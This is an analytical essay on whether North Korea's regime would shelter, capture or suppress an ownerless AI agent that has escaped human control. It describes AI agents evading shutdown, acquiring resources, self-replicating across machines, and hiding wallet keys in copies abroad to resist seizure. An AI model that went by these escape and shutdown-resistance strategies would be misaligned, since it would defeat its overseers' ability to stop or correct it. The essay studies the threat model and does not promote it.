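# Whether North Korea's regime would shelter an AI agent it cannot command

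## The question, the regime and the kind of agent meant

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a job over many steps, such as writing code, sending messages or paying for services. People normally launch these agents and can switch them off. Some writers on AI risk expect a few agents to escape human control, earn the money they need to run and copy themselves from machine to machine, and some governments to let them stay. In the Rogue Replication Timeline, an offshoot of the scenario *AI 2027*, many countries make it a crime to pay or assist rogue AIs, while other, unnamed countries "simply embrace the enhanced labor force". It is easy to imagine North Korea among them.

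The regime's reason to shelter such an agent would be money. In late October 2026 hackers took $6.36 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI has confirmed that they were North Korean (Reddy, 2026, *FBI confirms North Korea behind record $6.36B Binance crypto heist*). The sum equals 22 per cent of North Korea's 2025 gross domestic product (Lee, 2026, *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say*). A government that relies partly on stolen cryptocurrency ought to have a use for an AI agent that earns it.

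But the same government punishes any power it does not command. Human Rights Watch's *North Korea* (2026) records more surveillance, tighter control of information and new limits on market activity during 2025, as food insecurity worsened. Rulers who restrict trade while people go hungry value control highly, and an agent that answers to nobody would be a power inside the country that its leader, Kim Jong Un, could not command. The question is which of these considerations would matter more to the regime.

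### An agent without an owner

An *ownerless agent* is an AI agent that runs, earns money and copies itself without any person or organisation controlling it. "Rogue AI" means the same here. The idea owes much to METR, which measures what AI systems can do. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits METR's 2024 threat model with making agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown a distinct class of threat. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a close equivalent, a population of copies that keeps running after its task ends, without authorisation from any principal (the person or body an agent acts for).

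An agent can lose its owner in ordinary ways. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine agents that hold their own cryptocurrency wallets and keep trading after the owner dies or loses the keys. In their scenario, an agent stops only when its money runs out, and anyone who adds funds to the wallet revives it. An organisation may also believe it has shut down copies of an agent that still exist. Or someone may deliberately give up control, which Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call "launch-and-detach" in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. The fully developed agent they describe works without real-time oversight, gets and spends its own resources, moves or copies itself so that no single party can easily shut it down, and changes its methods when conditions change. They wrote in April 2026 that no complete example existed yet, but they expected one before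 long.

The regime would not be able to see an agent's history. An agent that asked for server space might have no owner, or it might be the tool of a foreign intelligence service, which could make it behave exactly like an ownerless agent for as long as the service wished. The regime would therefore have to decide how to respond without being able to confirm that the agent had no owner.

An agent that North Korea itself deploys falls outside this question, however little supervision it gets. 38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes a state that adopts AI to run its operations, maintain control and project influence abroad. An agent counts as commanded if somebody in the chain of command can stop it, change its task and take its money. Air and colleagues similarly distinguish people who deploy self-replicating agents from agents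 that replicate on their own initiative.

The offshoot of *AI 2027* defines "rogue" more broadly, to include many agents that still follow their launchers' instructions and pay them, as well as agents that states send out for cyberwarfare. This makes state support for "rogue AI" look more likely than it is, because some of that support goes to a state's own tools. Under the narrower definition, an agent that Pyongyang had launched would become ownerless only once nobody could recall or redirect it.

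### What a haven would have to supply

A *haven* is a territory whose government knowingly lets an ownerless agent run and protects it from outside shutdown. An agent that runs on a North Korean server without the government's knowledge has only a hiding place, even if a bribed official knows it is there. Such bribery is plausible, since Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026 Country Report — North Korea* (2026) describes security agencies so corrupt that many of the people they target buy their way out of trouble. But the official's silence would protect the agent only until a superior found out.

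Qu and colleagues give a condition for an agent to pay its own way, and it doubles as a list of what the agent needs:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

The left side is expected revenue over a period such as a week. The right side is the total cost of running the model, of outside tools, of servers and storage, of transaction fees, and of failed attempts. A host government could cover the model and server costs by giving the agent machines and electricity. It could do little about the rest, because the customers and most of the tools are abroad. To deal with them, the agent needs a reliable network connection and a way to spend what it earns.

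An AI agent would need electricity, which is scarce in North Korea. Only 54.7 per cent of the population had access to it in 2022, according to World Bank data that Bertelsmann Stiftung cites. This national average is weak evidence about one guarded server room in Pyongyang, but the room would still draw on that limited supply.

Spending money is also harder than it looks. An agent has no legal identity and struggles to open a bank account, so Qu and colleagues expect it to rely on cryptocurrency and on firms that accept cryptocurrency. North Korean protection would not extend to the agent's wallet. *US moves to disrupt North Korean crypto theft* (Reddy, 2026) reports that the FBI published hundreds of wallet addresses after the Binance theft, and that within two weeks a court had allowed the US Department of Justice to seize more than $1.2 billion of the stolen money. An agent that mixed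 its funds with Pyongyang's might find them even harder to spend.

North Korea's strongest offer to an AI agent is protection from outside shutdown. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) explains that a government can claim legal power over a data centre because it stands on the government's territory or because its operator is headquartered there. At least two governments can therefore claim power over a server that an American firm runs in a third country. Foreign governments have neither basis for claiming power over a machine that the North Korean state runs on its own soil. Machines that North Koreans rent or run in China would lack this protection, since China could act against them.

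How much the agent needs that protection depends on how many copies it has elsewhere. Qu and colleagues say a line of copies persists when new copies appear faster than existing ones are taken down, or $\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$. A haven reduces takedowns by outsiders, but it also lets one government shut down every copy in the country by cutting the power. An agent with few copies elsewhere would gain a good deal from a haven but would be badly exposed if that government changed its mind. An agent with thousands of copies around the world hardly needs a haven.

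### Four possible responses

The regime could *host* the agent, letting it run on its own terms in return for a share of its earnings or other services. It could *capture* the agent by seizing a copy and the machines it runs on, then making that copy work under orders. It could *suppress* the agent as a threat, shutting it down and punishing whoever let it in. Or it could keep to *arm's-length dealing*, buying from the agent or selling to it abroad without hosting it.

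| Response | Where the agent runs | Who gives it orders | The telling sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | North Korean machines | Nobody | The agent refuses a request, and officials leave its code and wallet alone |
| Capture | Machines that a state agency holds | That agency | Officers alter the model or its instructions and take all the proceeds |
| Suppress | Nowhere in the country that officials know of | Nobody | Officers wipe the machines and arrest the people responsible |
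| Arm's-length dealing | Abroad | Nobody in North Korea | Money or data changes hands, but the state supplies no shelter |

Hosting and capture would look much alike from outside, since in both cases the agent earns money and the state profits. They differ in whether the agent can refuse the state and keep running. If it can, the state is hosting it. Control of the wallet is a useful clue. Qu and colleagues sketch an arrangement in which an agent keeps a private wallet and passes on the surplus above a threshold to its developer, as a kind of tax. If the state took the developer's place, that would be hosting. In another arrangement, the agent and developer share a single wallet, and the developer can hobble the agent by draining it. If the state held that wallet, the agent would be close to capture.

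Hu and Fangting find a similar range of treatment in the law on unowned animals. Whoever captures a wild animal acquires it, while governments protect mustangs as heritage and exterminate feral pigs as pests. They stress that an animal's classification, rather than its abilities, determines who is responsible for it. The comparison fails in one important respect: an agent, unlike a horse, can be copied, so a government that captures one copy has no hold on the others. Suppression has the same limit, because it removes the agent only from North Korean machines.

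A captured copy is also no longer ownerless, because Pyongyang owns it. So a state that captures every agent it finds is not a haven, even if it runs the copies for years and profits from them. The classification can also change. A government might host an agent for six months while its engineers learn how it works, and then capture it.

A *non-cooperating state* refuses to help others find or shut down rogue AI, whether or not it shelters any. North Korea could suppress every rogue agent on its territory and still ignore a US request for the logs. Models of rogue AI that treat hostile states as refuges may fail to separate refusing to cooperate from providing shelter.

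### Who would decide

Kim Jong Un came to power in December 2011 and is the third of his family to rule since 1948. Bertelsmann Stiftung calls the system an absolute one-man dictatorship, in which no other body holds a veto and no association exists outside the party and the state. Kim delegates powers to agencies and members of the elite, and rewards them with privileges or purges them. The agencies compete for his favour by showing loyalty and producing results. An agency that found a money-making AI agent would have a motive to present it as its own achievement, and rival agencies would have a motive to denounce it for harbouring the AI.

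On paper, the Workers' Party of Korea sets policy, and an assembly, a cabinet and courts carry it out under the State Affairs Commission. Kim heads both the party and the commission, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026). The constitution of May 2026 gave him new powers to veto laws and to dismiss the premier when the assembly is not sitting. It also allows him, for the first time, to delegate the use of nuclear weapons. The regime can therefore contemplate delegating even its gravest decision, but only to a state command body within its own hierarchy. The Ten Principles, a code issued in 1974, also require every citizen to be absolutely loyal to the leader.

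The secret police would probably be the first to take an interest in an unexplained program. The service, long known as the Ministry of State Security, changed its name in 2026. North Korea Leadership Watch's *Internal Security and IC Changes* translates the new name as National Intelligence Agency, while Daily NK's *North Korea’s new spy agency name* translates it as State Information Bureau. The service has traditionally decided who and what may cross the border, and it assigns at least one officer to each group of labourers abroad. North Korea Leadership Watch judges that traders at foreign trading companies are probably the largest group the service monitors, because they handle sensitive purchases and meet foreigners who might recruit them. North Korea Leadership Watch also expects the service to shift towards foreign intelligence and leave more local policing to others, though it says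 the changes could turn out to be cosmetic.

The Reconnaissance General Bureau, the military intelligence agency that runs much of the country's hacking, would see the agent differently. It has the people to take a program apart and an obvious use for one that earns money. The UK government names it among the bodies under UN sanctions that steal and defraud to pay for weapons programmes. The bureau also has a new name, though the old one is still more familiar. *N. Korea presumed to expand spy agency by bolstering intelligence capability* (The Korea Times, 2025) reports that South Korea's unification ministry presumed an expansion when the new name surfaced in September 2025, and Daily NK describes a single agency for satellite, cyber, signals and human intelligence. Office 39, the party bureau that gathers foreign currency for the leadership, would have an interest in the agent's earnings.

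The regime wants those proceeds, but it is not so desperate that it must take any offer. Sanctions restrict what it can sell and freeze its assets abroad, and enforcement continues. In October 2026 the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* announced measures against ten people and one entity over schemes that place North Koreans in remote technical jobs under false identities. Energy is still short and the currency has fallen sharply, so foreign money remains very welcome. Yet the economy grew by 3.5 per cent in 2025, its third year running above 3 per cent, helped by arms sales to Russia and trade with China, according to Jones's *Arms Sales to Russia and Trade With China*. Output is now above its level in 2017, when the UN imposed its toughest sanctions.

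The regime also tolerates some earners it did not create. About 450 officially sanctioned markets operate in the country, and Bertelsmann Stiftung notes that local authorities take a share of the merchants' surplus. These markets are the best domestic parallel for hosting an AI agent, though an imperfect one because the state can find the merchants.

### An answer by inference

No published study appears to ask directly whether North Korea would shelter an ownerless AI agent. The nearest is RUSI's *Algorithms of Evasion* (2026), on how North Korea and Iran finance their weapons programmes, which covers autonomous agents as a coming threat, but as tools of sanctions-evasion networks. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials deciding how Washington should respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Preserving security in a world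 with powerful AI* (2025) observes that traditional defence planning deals with states and human groups, not with self-directed AI systems.

Any answer therefore has to be inferred from several kinds of evidence. North Korea's written rules show what the regime forbids, though their drafters had people in mind. Its handling of the workers and hackers who earn its foreign currency shows how much independence it will allow in return for income. Historical cases show how it has treated fugitives, foreign investors and independent earners who came within its reach. Its current use of AI and its computing power limit what it could offer an agent or do with a captured one. Tests and incidents elsewhere show how agents behave when nobody commands them, but not what Pyongyang would want.

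The regime's treatment of people who earn foreign money for it probably deserves the most weight, because with them it has repeatedly faced a similar choice about a source of income that might escape its control. But the regime can arrest or recall a worker, and it has no such hold on an agent with copies abroad.

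## What North Korea's written rules say about independent actors

North Korea has no known law on ownerless AI agents, but it has a code of obedience that outranks its constitution in practice and three recent laws that treat foreign information as an enemy attack. An official who found an ownerless agent on a server in Pyongyang would have to consider these texts, because a rival could later quote them against the official.

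### The code of obedience

Kim Jong Il drafted the Ten Principles in 1974 with the party ideologist Hwang Jang-yop, soon after becoming the designated successor to his father, Kim Il Sung. Daily NK lists the ten original headings, which 65 clauses spelled out in detail. The fifth heading demands unconditional obedience in carrying out the leader's instructions. The ninth requires the party, the nation and the military to "move as one" under his sole leadership. Person's *The 1967 Purge of the Gapsan Faction* links the code's origins to the removal of a rival group in the party in 1967.

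The regime left the Ten Principles unchanged for 39 years, then revised them in the summer of 2013. It cut five clauses, dropped every reference to communism and the dictatorship of the proletariat, and added the country's nuclear arms to the prologue, according to the reports collected in North Korean Economy Watch's *DPRK updates “Ten Principles”* (2013). *Program for the Legitimization of Kim Jong-un Regime* (Ishimaru, 2014) shows photographs of a smuggled copy, a pocket-sized book that party members must be able to recite in full. Article 3 now requires them to defend to the death the authority of Kim Il Sung, Kim Jong Il and "the Party", which Ishimaru says means Kim Jong Un. Because the revision removed much of the doctrine but kept the demand for obedience, an AI agent that made money like a capitalist would probably violate the code less than one that refused an instruction.

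Article 4 deals with rival sources of authority. Its seventh clause, which ASIAPRESS (2020) quotes, requires people to keep the party's directives strictly apart from the words of individual officials. They may not call an official's remarks a "command" or a "conclusion", systematically pass them on, or discuss them as a group. If even a minister's words cannot be a command, it is hard to see how a program's refusal could bind anybody. The regime showed how seriously it took rival authority four months after the party announced the revision, when it executed Kim's uncle Jang Song Thaek.

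Enforcement starts with self-criticism sessions, held by organisations to which every citizen must belong. At each session, everyone publicly confesses a political offence and then accuses somebody else of one committed in the previous week. *Digital Architecture of Control* (Baek, 2024), which draws on interviews with defectors, adds that withholding knowledge of another person's political offence is a crime. Reporting others is therefore a legal duty as well as a way to get ahead. Officials store the damaging information from the sessions, and the regime profiles citizens when it allots jobs, housing, schooling, health care and food, according to Radio Free Asia's *HRNK Releases Report on Human Rights Denial at the Local Level*. The party's Organization and Guidance Department, which Collins calls a control tower in *North Korea's Organization and Guidance Department*, oversees this system.

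The clauses are so broad that almost any act can count as a breach. According to Daily NK's *The Road to One-Man Dictatorial Rule*, the accused then either takes the punishment or pays a bribe. An official who finds an unexplained program on a server can avoid relying on luck only by reporting it at once.

### Three laws against foreign information

Defectors and human rights organisations call the three statutes that the regime added between 2020 and 2023 the "three evil laws", a label recorded in Daily NK's *North Korea’s law on rejecting reactionary ideology and culture*. Daily NK, a Seoul-based outlet with sources inside the country, has published full texts of two of them. There is fair reason to trust these texts, because NK News' *North Korea continues crackdown on foreign music, outside information, and porn* reports that Pyongyang later released the 2020 law itself, and South Korea's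 unification ministry told ASIAPRESS (2023) that it had the same document for the 2023 law.

The first is the Reactionary Ideology and Culture Rejection Act of December 2020. The act defines its target very broadly, according to Daily NK's *Reactionary Ideology and Culture Rejection Act* (2023), an unofficial translation of the version amended in August 2022. The definition covers the culture of "hostile forces", including South Korean publications, and anything "impure and absurd" that is foreign to the North's own style.

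The Youth Education Guarantee Act followed in September 2021. A source inside the country told Daily NK that the law aimed to have young people think and act solely on orders from the party and Kim Jong Un, and that offenders faced five to ten years of forced labour. This is one person's account, so it is weaker evidence than the law's text. Daily NK's *Breaking the mold* includes parts of Article 41, which bans young people from importing, storing, reproducing or consuming "impure publications and propaganda", and from speaking or writing in ways that are "not our own".

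The Pyongyang Cultural Language Protection Act of January 2023 targets South Korean vocabulary, spelling and intonation, which it calls "puppet language". A young woman may no longer call her boyfriend *oppa* ("elder brother"), as South Koreans do. According to the text in Daily NK's *The Pyongyang Cultural Language Protection Act* (2023), speaking in the South Korean style now carries at least six years of labour, up from a maximum of two under the 2020 law as it stood in August 2022.

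| Conduct | Law | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Watching or keeping South Korean films, books or recordings | 2020 | 5 to 10 years of labour, more in serious cases |
| Bringing in or distributing them | 2020 | Labour for life |
| Bringing in or distributing a hostile country's films or books in bulk, or to many people | 2020 | Labour for life, or death |
| Failing to report such acts by others | 2020 | Short-term disciplinary labour |
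| Speaking or writing in the South Korean style | 2023 | 6 years of labour or more; in serious cases life or death |
| Teaching that style or circulating works that use it | 2023 | 10 years of labour or more; in serious cases life or death |
| Using a phone or computer without the state's language filter | 2023 | A fine |

The article on South Korean films sets a maximum sentence of life, but a general clause in the same law allows the death penalty for anyone who brings in, views or distributes reactionary material, whatever their social class. The authorities seem to use this clause. Daily NK's *Supressing Foreign Influence* (2024) cites a report that they publicly executed a senior official's daughter for watching and distributing South Korean entertainment shows. The Star's *Death penalty for saying ‘oppa’?* (2025) reports that South Korea's justice ministry analysed the North's revised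 criminal code and found in May 2025 that Pyongyang had widened the scope of the death penalty for such offences.

The clauses on officials get less notice but matter more for an AI agent. Under the 2020 law, a supervisor whose lax control lets foreign culture in faces unpaid labour, demotion or dismissal. An institution whose careless control of its computer network leaves an opening pays a fine of up to 1.5 million won, and in serious cases the state closes it. The 2023 law adds at least three months of unpaid labour for failing to monitor internet use properly. It also forbids inspectors to take bribes to ignore violations, and labels anyone who shields an offender a traitor. A manager could therefore be punished over an agent without having agreed to shelter it.

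### Controls inside the machines

The regime also builds its rules into phones and networks. Almost nobody has unrestricted access to the internet. Baek reports that access is allowed only for specific purposes and users, while an estimated fifth of the population uses Mirae, a Wi-Fi network connected to a closed domestic intranet. About seven million people own North Korean smartphones, most of which do not connect even to the intranet.

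On these phones every permitted file carries a digital signature, a code that shows the state has approved it. The software refuses to open foreign files that lack one and sometimes deletes them. An application called Trace Viewer can take screenshots at any time and switch on the microphone without the user's knowledge. In 2015 the security researchers Florian Grunow and Niklaus Schiess showed that Red Star, the state's own computer operating system, marks documents and media files with a hidden watermark that identifies the machine. Investigators who find a forbidden file can therefore work out whose computers it has passed through.

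People with technical skill do get around these restrictions. Baek describes students who reached the global internet without permission, and a second-year student at the Pyongyang University of Science and Technology whom the authorities arrested in late 2021 for hacking into other people's accounts. Secret police officers have also gone online illicitly. But there must be very few people who could do so for long on a machine powerful enough to run a capable model. An agent from abroad would almost certainly need help from someone who answers to superiors at an institution with licensed access.

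### Applying the rules to an agent

If an agent running on a foreign-trained model reached a server at such an institution, the first difficulty would be the model itself. A model trained on the open internet contains a great deal of information about South Korea and the Kim family, and will usually answer questions about both. Its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are therefore similar to a smuggled library. They are harder to inspect than smuggled films, because a censor can watch a whole film but cannot tell what weights contain by reading them. The censor would have to question the model, and no list of questions would cover everything. The weights also work offline, so disconnecting the server from the internet would not remove the forbidden knowledge.

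It is less certain that a North Korean prosecutor would call model weights contraband. The offences in the 2020 law concern films, recordings, books, songs and pictures. The text does not mention software of this kind, though its catch-all definition could be read to include it. The language law applies more directly, because Article 26 bans the use of programs that display South Korean language and Article 15 requires institutions to stop internet users from copying them. Few North Koreans can post anything online, so a foreign model has probably learned most of its Korean from South Korean writing, and using it in Korean would probably violate Article 26.

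Officials could get round that problem by filtering the agent's output. Article 30 requires institutions to install the state's language-scrubbing software on servers as well as phones, and a similar filter would leave the agent's weights untouched. Retraining the model would clean up its language more thoroughly, but an agent whose weights officials may rewrite is a captured one. The 2020 law also leaves room for exceptions. It bans foreign material that is "banned or unapproved", which implies that somebody can approve it. Baek found that vendors sell old Chinese, Indian, Vietnamese and Soviet-era films with the state's approval. Like foreign films, the agent's weights would be forbidden until someone with enough authority permitted them.

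The Ten Principles bind people, and an agent is not a citizen, so if it disobeyed, the breach would belong to whoever was responsible for it. Suppose an officer told the agent to attack a South Korean bank and it declined. Hosting, by definition, would mean leaving it alone after that. The officer would then be protecting something that had refused an order from a chain of command that ends with Kim. This looks like a plain breach of the fifth and ninth principles, neither of which makes an exception for revenue.

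If Kim himself had ordered that the agent be left to run, however, the officer would obey by not interfering, and a colleague who wiped the server would be disloyal. The code forbids officials from hosting an agent on their own initiative, but it cannot forbid hosting that the leader orders, because it exists to enforce his instructions.

An agent would also have to limit its contact with North Koreans. If it answered ordinary citizens' questions about life in Seoul, it would be spreading forbidden material to many people at once, the conduct that draws the heaviest sentences. An agent that dealt only with foreign customers would avoid most of this risk, but its technicians would still read its messages. Article 20 of the 2020 law forbids anyone to keep or use hostile or found material with impure contents without reporting it. The secret police would probably want to know what the technicians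 had asked the agent.

The 2020 and 2023 laws both provide for the confiscation of anything earned by breaking them. An official who discovered an illegal agent holding money would have legal cover to take all of it, but not to agree to a percentage. Going by the texts alone, officials could easily justify capturing or suppressing the agent, but they would need permission from the top to host it.

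### The nuclear law and the dead hand

One North Korean law seems to suggest more tolerance for independent action. An earlier BTI country report notes that in September 2022 North Korea passed a law updating its nuclear doctrine. Article 3 of that law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the system that commands the nuclear forces. A regime that would allow its most dangerous weapons to be fired without a fresh order might also tolerate a program that earns money unsupervised.

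The clause recalls the Soviet "Dead Hand", a late Cold War system designed to retaliate even if the leadership had been killed. Before the law existed, Michiru Nishida of Japan's foreign ministry argued at a forum in Seoul, covered by Asia Times, that North Korea would ultimately want a similar system because it would be the strongest deterrent against an attack that killed the leader. With such a system, a dictator would also not have to rely on subordinates who might refuse a final order, as Albert Speer did when Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's infrastructure in 1945. Asia Times said there was no evidence that Kim was building one.

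A dictator who distrusts his officers might well prefer a machine because it cannot refuse his orders. That reason does not apply to an ownerless agent, which can refuse them.

The wording of the law supports the same reading. Article 3 places the nuclear forces under Kim's sole command, and the automatic strike follows a plan decided in advance. Kim chooses the targets and the trigger while he is alive, and the system carries out his choice if he cannot. "Automatically" could describe officers who hold sealed orders and launch without asking, rather than a machine. The clause therefore provides for carrying out Kim's decisions after his death, and it is little evidence of whether the regime would tolerate an actor that makes its own.

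A false alarm could set off the strike, and nobody might be able to recall it once Kim was dead and the command system broken. The regime is apparently prepared to give up its power to stop something if its survival is at stake. An AI agent that brought in foreign currency would offer much less than survival, and it would keep choosing its own actions every day, which could embarrass Kim while he was alive.

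### Permission from the top

Written rules predict officials' behaviour better than Kim's. A middle-ranking official can safely defend reporting an agent, seizing it or wiping the server, but would struggle to defend a private bargain with it. Bribery makes the rules somewhat less reliable as a guide, although Baek's interviews suggest that bribing local authorities over foreign media has become harder. Enforcement is also incomplete. Four years after the youth law passed, Daily NK found young people still watching South Korean videos and using South Korean slang among friends. But they do this privately and briefly, whereas an agent that ran for months, drew electricity and moved money abroad would need many more people to keep quiet.

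BTI notes, however, that the leader stands above the law, so no clause would prevent Kim from making an exception for a profitable agent. The regime has already made one for the markets it permits. The texts don't indicate how much an agent would have to earn to get the same treatment.

The closest existing exception is for technicians the state sends abroad to earn foreign currency. They work online, among foreigners, with access to almost everything the three laws forbid at home. Defectors who served on these teams told Baek they also bought and wrote software to monitor one another.

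## How the state controls the people who earn its foreign currency

The state takes most of what North Korea's IT workers earn abroad. An ownerless agent would seek the same access to the outside economy without the supervision they work under, so it would be more like the foreign brokers the regime also relies on and cannot discipline.

### How much comes in

The most detailed public figures come from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Eleven governments, including those of the United States, South Korea and Japan, set it up after Russia vetoed renewing the UN's panel of experts in March 2024. According to MSMT's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), stolen cryptocurrency supplied about a third of the country's foreign currency in 2024. Hackers stole at least $1.19 billion that year, which implies total foreign earnings of roughly $3.6 billion.

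That theft figure is a minimum, because MSMT counts only thefts that its member governments could attribute to North Korea with high certainty. By September 2025, that year's count had reached $1.65 billion, most of it stolen from the exchange Bybit. The US State Department then reported another $400 million, which brought the 2025 total to more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

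TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts the 2026 total at $7.4 billion by 30 October. The Binance theft accounts for $6.36 billion of that, leaving about $1 billion from everything else. Income this uneven is hard to budget around, so the regime might value a steady earner more than the amount it brings in would suggest.

The analysis firms work from public transaction records but differ over which thefts to count. TRM Labs counts $12.8 billion since 2017. Its competitor Chainalysis counts $13.24 billion since 2021, including attacks it only suspects were North Korean. The Taiwanese news report *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (品傳媒, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether Chainalysis had already included Binance in its total. It probably had, since the two totals would otherwise be billions of dollars further apart.

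The regime also receives less than its hackers steal. TRM Labs reports that nearly $2.7 billion was frozen soon after the Binance theft, mostly by issuers of dollar-pegged tokens. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) describes how the thieves rushed to get rid of such tokens before the freeze, swapping $325 million of them for $285 million in ether in about 20 minutes, a loss of 12 per cent.

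Estimates for IT workers are much weaker. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts their earnings at $350 million to $800 million a year as of 2024 but does not explain how it reached that range. *Hidden Enablers*, also from CSIS, cites a UN estimate of up to $600 million. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that all North Korean labourers abroad, including construction and factory workers, earned the government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. If IT workers brought in $800 million, they would account for even the highest estimate for all labourers, and the tens of thousands of others would have contributed nothing.

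A head count gives a rough check on the CSIS range of $350 million to $800 million a year. MSMT found 1,000 to 1,500 IT workers in China, where the great majority of those abroad live, and says a worker may earn up to $10,000 a month. Even if 1,500 workers all earned that maximum, they would gross $180 million a year. Reaching $350 million would take about 2,900 such workers, and $800 million would take about 6,700. Some teams work remotely from inside North Korea, and a count of overseas workers would miss them, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Still, the lower end of the range is easier to believe than the upper end.

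### Who collects it

Office 39, which also runs illicit businesses, has many rivals in gathering foreign currency. MSMT traces only one IT team to it, a company in the Chinese border city of Dandong. The party's munitions department runs the most IT companies, through the 313 General Bureau. The atomic energy ministry has programmers in Shenyang and Dandong, the defence ministry has teams in several countries, and the secret police took over a group of programmers in Laos in 2023.

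These bodies usually work through trading and front companies. By most accounts, the companies owe their parent agency a quota of foreign currency, and earners also make "loyalty payments", gifts to the leader that are nominally voluntary but that few people would dare to skip. The lines of command overlap. One MSMT government believes that, for major hacking operations, Kim Jong Un probably has a direct line to the Reconnaissance General Bureau and, if necessary, to individual hacking units.

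Every known earner in this system belongs to an agency, and the agency answers for it. An ownerless agent would belong to none.

The regime does let some units fund their own operations. Andariel, a hacking group inside the Reconnaissance General Bureau, uses ransomware attacks to cover expenses such as rented servers. An ownerless agent would seek a similar arrangement, buying its computing power with its own earnings. But Andariel's hackers are under military command, and their main job is espionage.

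### What keeps an IT worker in line

The state's control begins with selection. Moranbong University sends the Reconnaissance General Bureau's hacking units talented graduates, often from well-connected families, who have more to lose than most North Koreans. Former workers and US prosecutors have described the usual arrangements for IT teams abroad: managers hold the passports and set monthly earnings targets, close relatives stay in North Korea, and workers who keep missing their targets risk recall. Each group of labourers also has a security officer, and IT team members use software to watch one another.

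The state's share is better documented. MSMT says the government takes 80 to 90 per cent of the wages of its labourers abroad and tightly controls their movements and their contact with outsiders. In some cases it takes more than the worker has earned, leaving him in debt to the state. A percentage cut below 100 could not exceed his earnings, so at least some workers must owe a fixed sum however much they earn. For example, a worker who owes $8,500 a month but earns only $6,000 after losing a client would end the month $2,500 in debt, bearing the whole loss himself.

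An IT worker also controls little of what his job depends on. According to CSIS, accomplices in the United States receive the laptops that employers send and keep them running in "laptop farms" so that the worker can operate them remotely under someone else's name. Other accomplices forge identities and move the pay. If he left, he would lose the name, the equipment and probably the payment account.

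The regime accepts political risk for this income. These workers see daily what the three laws forbid at home, and Lowy Institute's *North Korea’s overseas workers fund the regime* suggests that workers abroad may undermine the government as well as fund it. The regime seems to tolerate this contact with foreign information when it has a strong hold on the worker, so such contact would not by itself rule out an AI agent.

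### What a worker would gain by leaving

If the state takes 85 per cent of his earnings, a programmer in Shenyang who brings in $10,000 a month, the most that MSMT expects, keeps $1,500. That is $18,000 a year, more than double the roughly $7,500 that the average North Korean labourer in Russia earns before deductions. He is rich compared with North Koreans on building sites, so he has a reason to behave if he wants to keep the job.

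If he defected, he could not keep the other $8,500, because his employer hired him under a false identity. Suppose he found legal work at $4,000 a month, an invented but plausible figure. He would be $2,500 a month better off, or $30,000 a year. But he would probably never see his family again, and the state might punish them for his escape. Few parents would accept that loss and that risk for an extra $30,000 a year.

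Theft could bring a worker far more than his retained pay, but stolen money is not much use to him without a launderer. In March 2024 a developer who investigators believe was a North Korean IT worker took $62.5 million in ether from Munchables, a cryptocurrency game, equal to almost 3,500 years of the Shenyang programmer's retained pay. The money was returned the next day. Outside services that could move it to another network accepted no more than three ether at a time, the network's own route imposed a 14-day wait, and the thief cashed out only $6,220. MSMT does not establish whether the developer was stealing for the state or for himself, but an AI agent without a launderer would have the same difficulty in either case.

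The same sums would be hard on an agent. If the state took a share $s$ of revenue first, Qu and colleagues' condition for an agent to pay its own way would become:

$$(1-s)\,\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C$$

Here $C$ stands for all the agent's costs. If the state took 80 per cent of its earnings, the agent would have to earn five times its costs to cover them, and at 90 per cent, ten times. Free machines and electricity would make this easier, but then the state would own what the agent runs on. A government that wanted to host an agent for long would probably have to accept a much smaller share than it takes from its own citizens.

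### The same levers applied to software

Most of what keeps the programmer in Shenyang obedient would do nothing to an agent.

| Lever | Hold on an IT worker | Hold on an ownerless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Family at home | Very strong | None |
| Fear of prison or execution | Strong | None; officers can delete a copy, but other copies carry on |
| Ideology and self-criticism | Some, probably less after years online | None; it could recite the Ten Principles and ignore them |
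| Passport | Strong; without one he cannot travel or settle legally | None; a copy crosses a border as a file |
| Minders and monitoring software | Strong | Partial; officers can record what it does but may not understand why |
| Debt to the state | Strong while he hopes to go home | Weak; it can abandon the debt along with the server |
| Custody of machines | Weak; he can find another laptop | Strong over copies inside the country, none over the rest |
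| Wallet keys and payment accounts | Strong when managers or accomplices hold them | Strong if the keys are on a state machine |
| Electricity and network access | Weak abroad | Strong and immediate, but using it stops the income too |

The state would control an AI agent mainly through custody of the machines it runs on. Officers who control a server can pause the agent, copy its files, restore an earlier version or search its memory for the keys to its wallet. They would not need to persuade or frighten it, and they could practise these methods on one copy while another kept earning money.

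An agent could protect its money by using a wallet that requires several keys and leaving some of the keys with copies of itself abroad. The regime could then stop the local copy but not empty the wallet. This protection would be far from complete, because North Korean hackers specialise in getting round it. In February 2025 they attacked the exchange Bybit, which kept its coins in a wallet that needed several people's approval. They altered the web page on which staff approved transfers, and the staff handed over control of the wallet while believing they were signing a routine payment.

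Copies abroad would also weaken the regime's threat to cut the agent's power, because the agent could replace what it lost but the regime would lose its share of the revenue.

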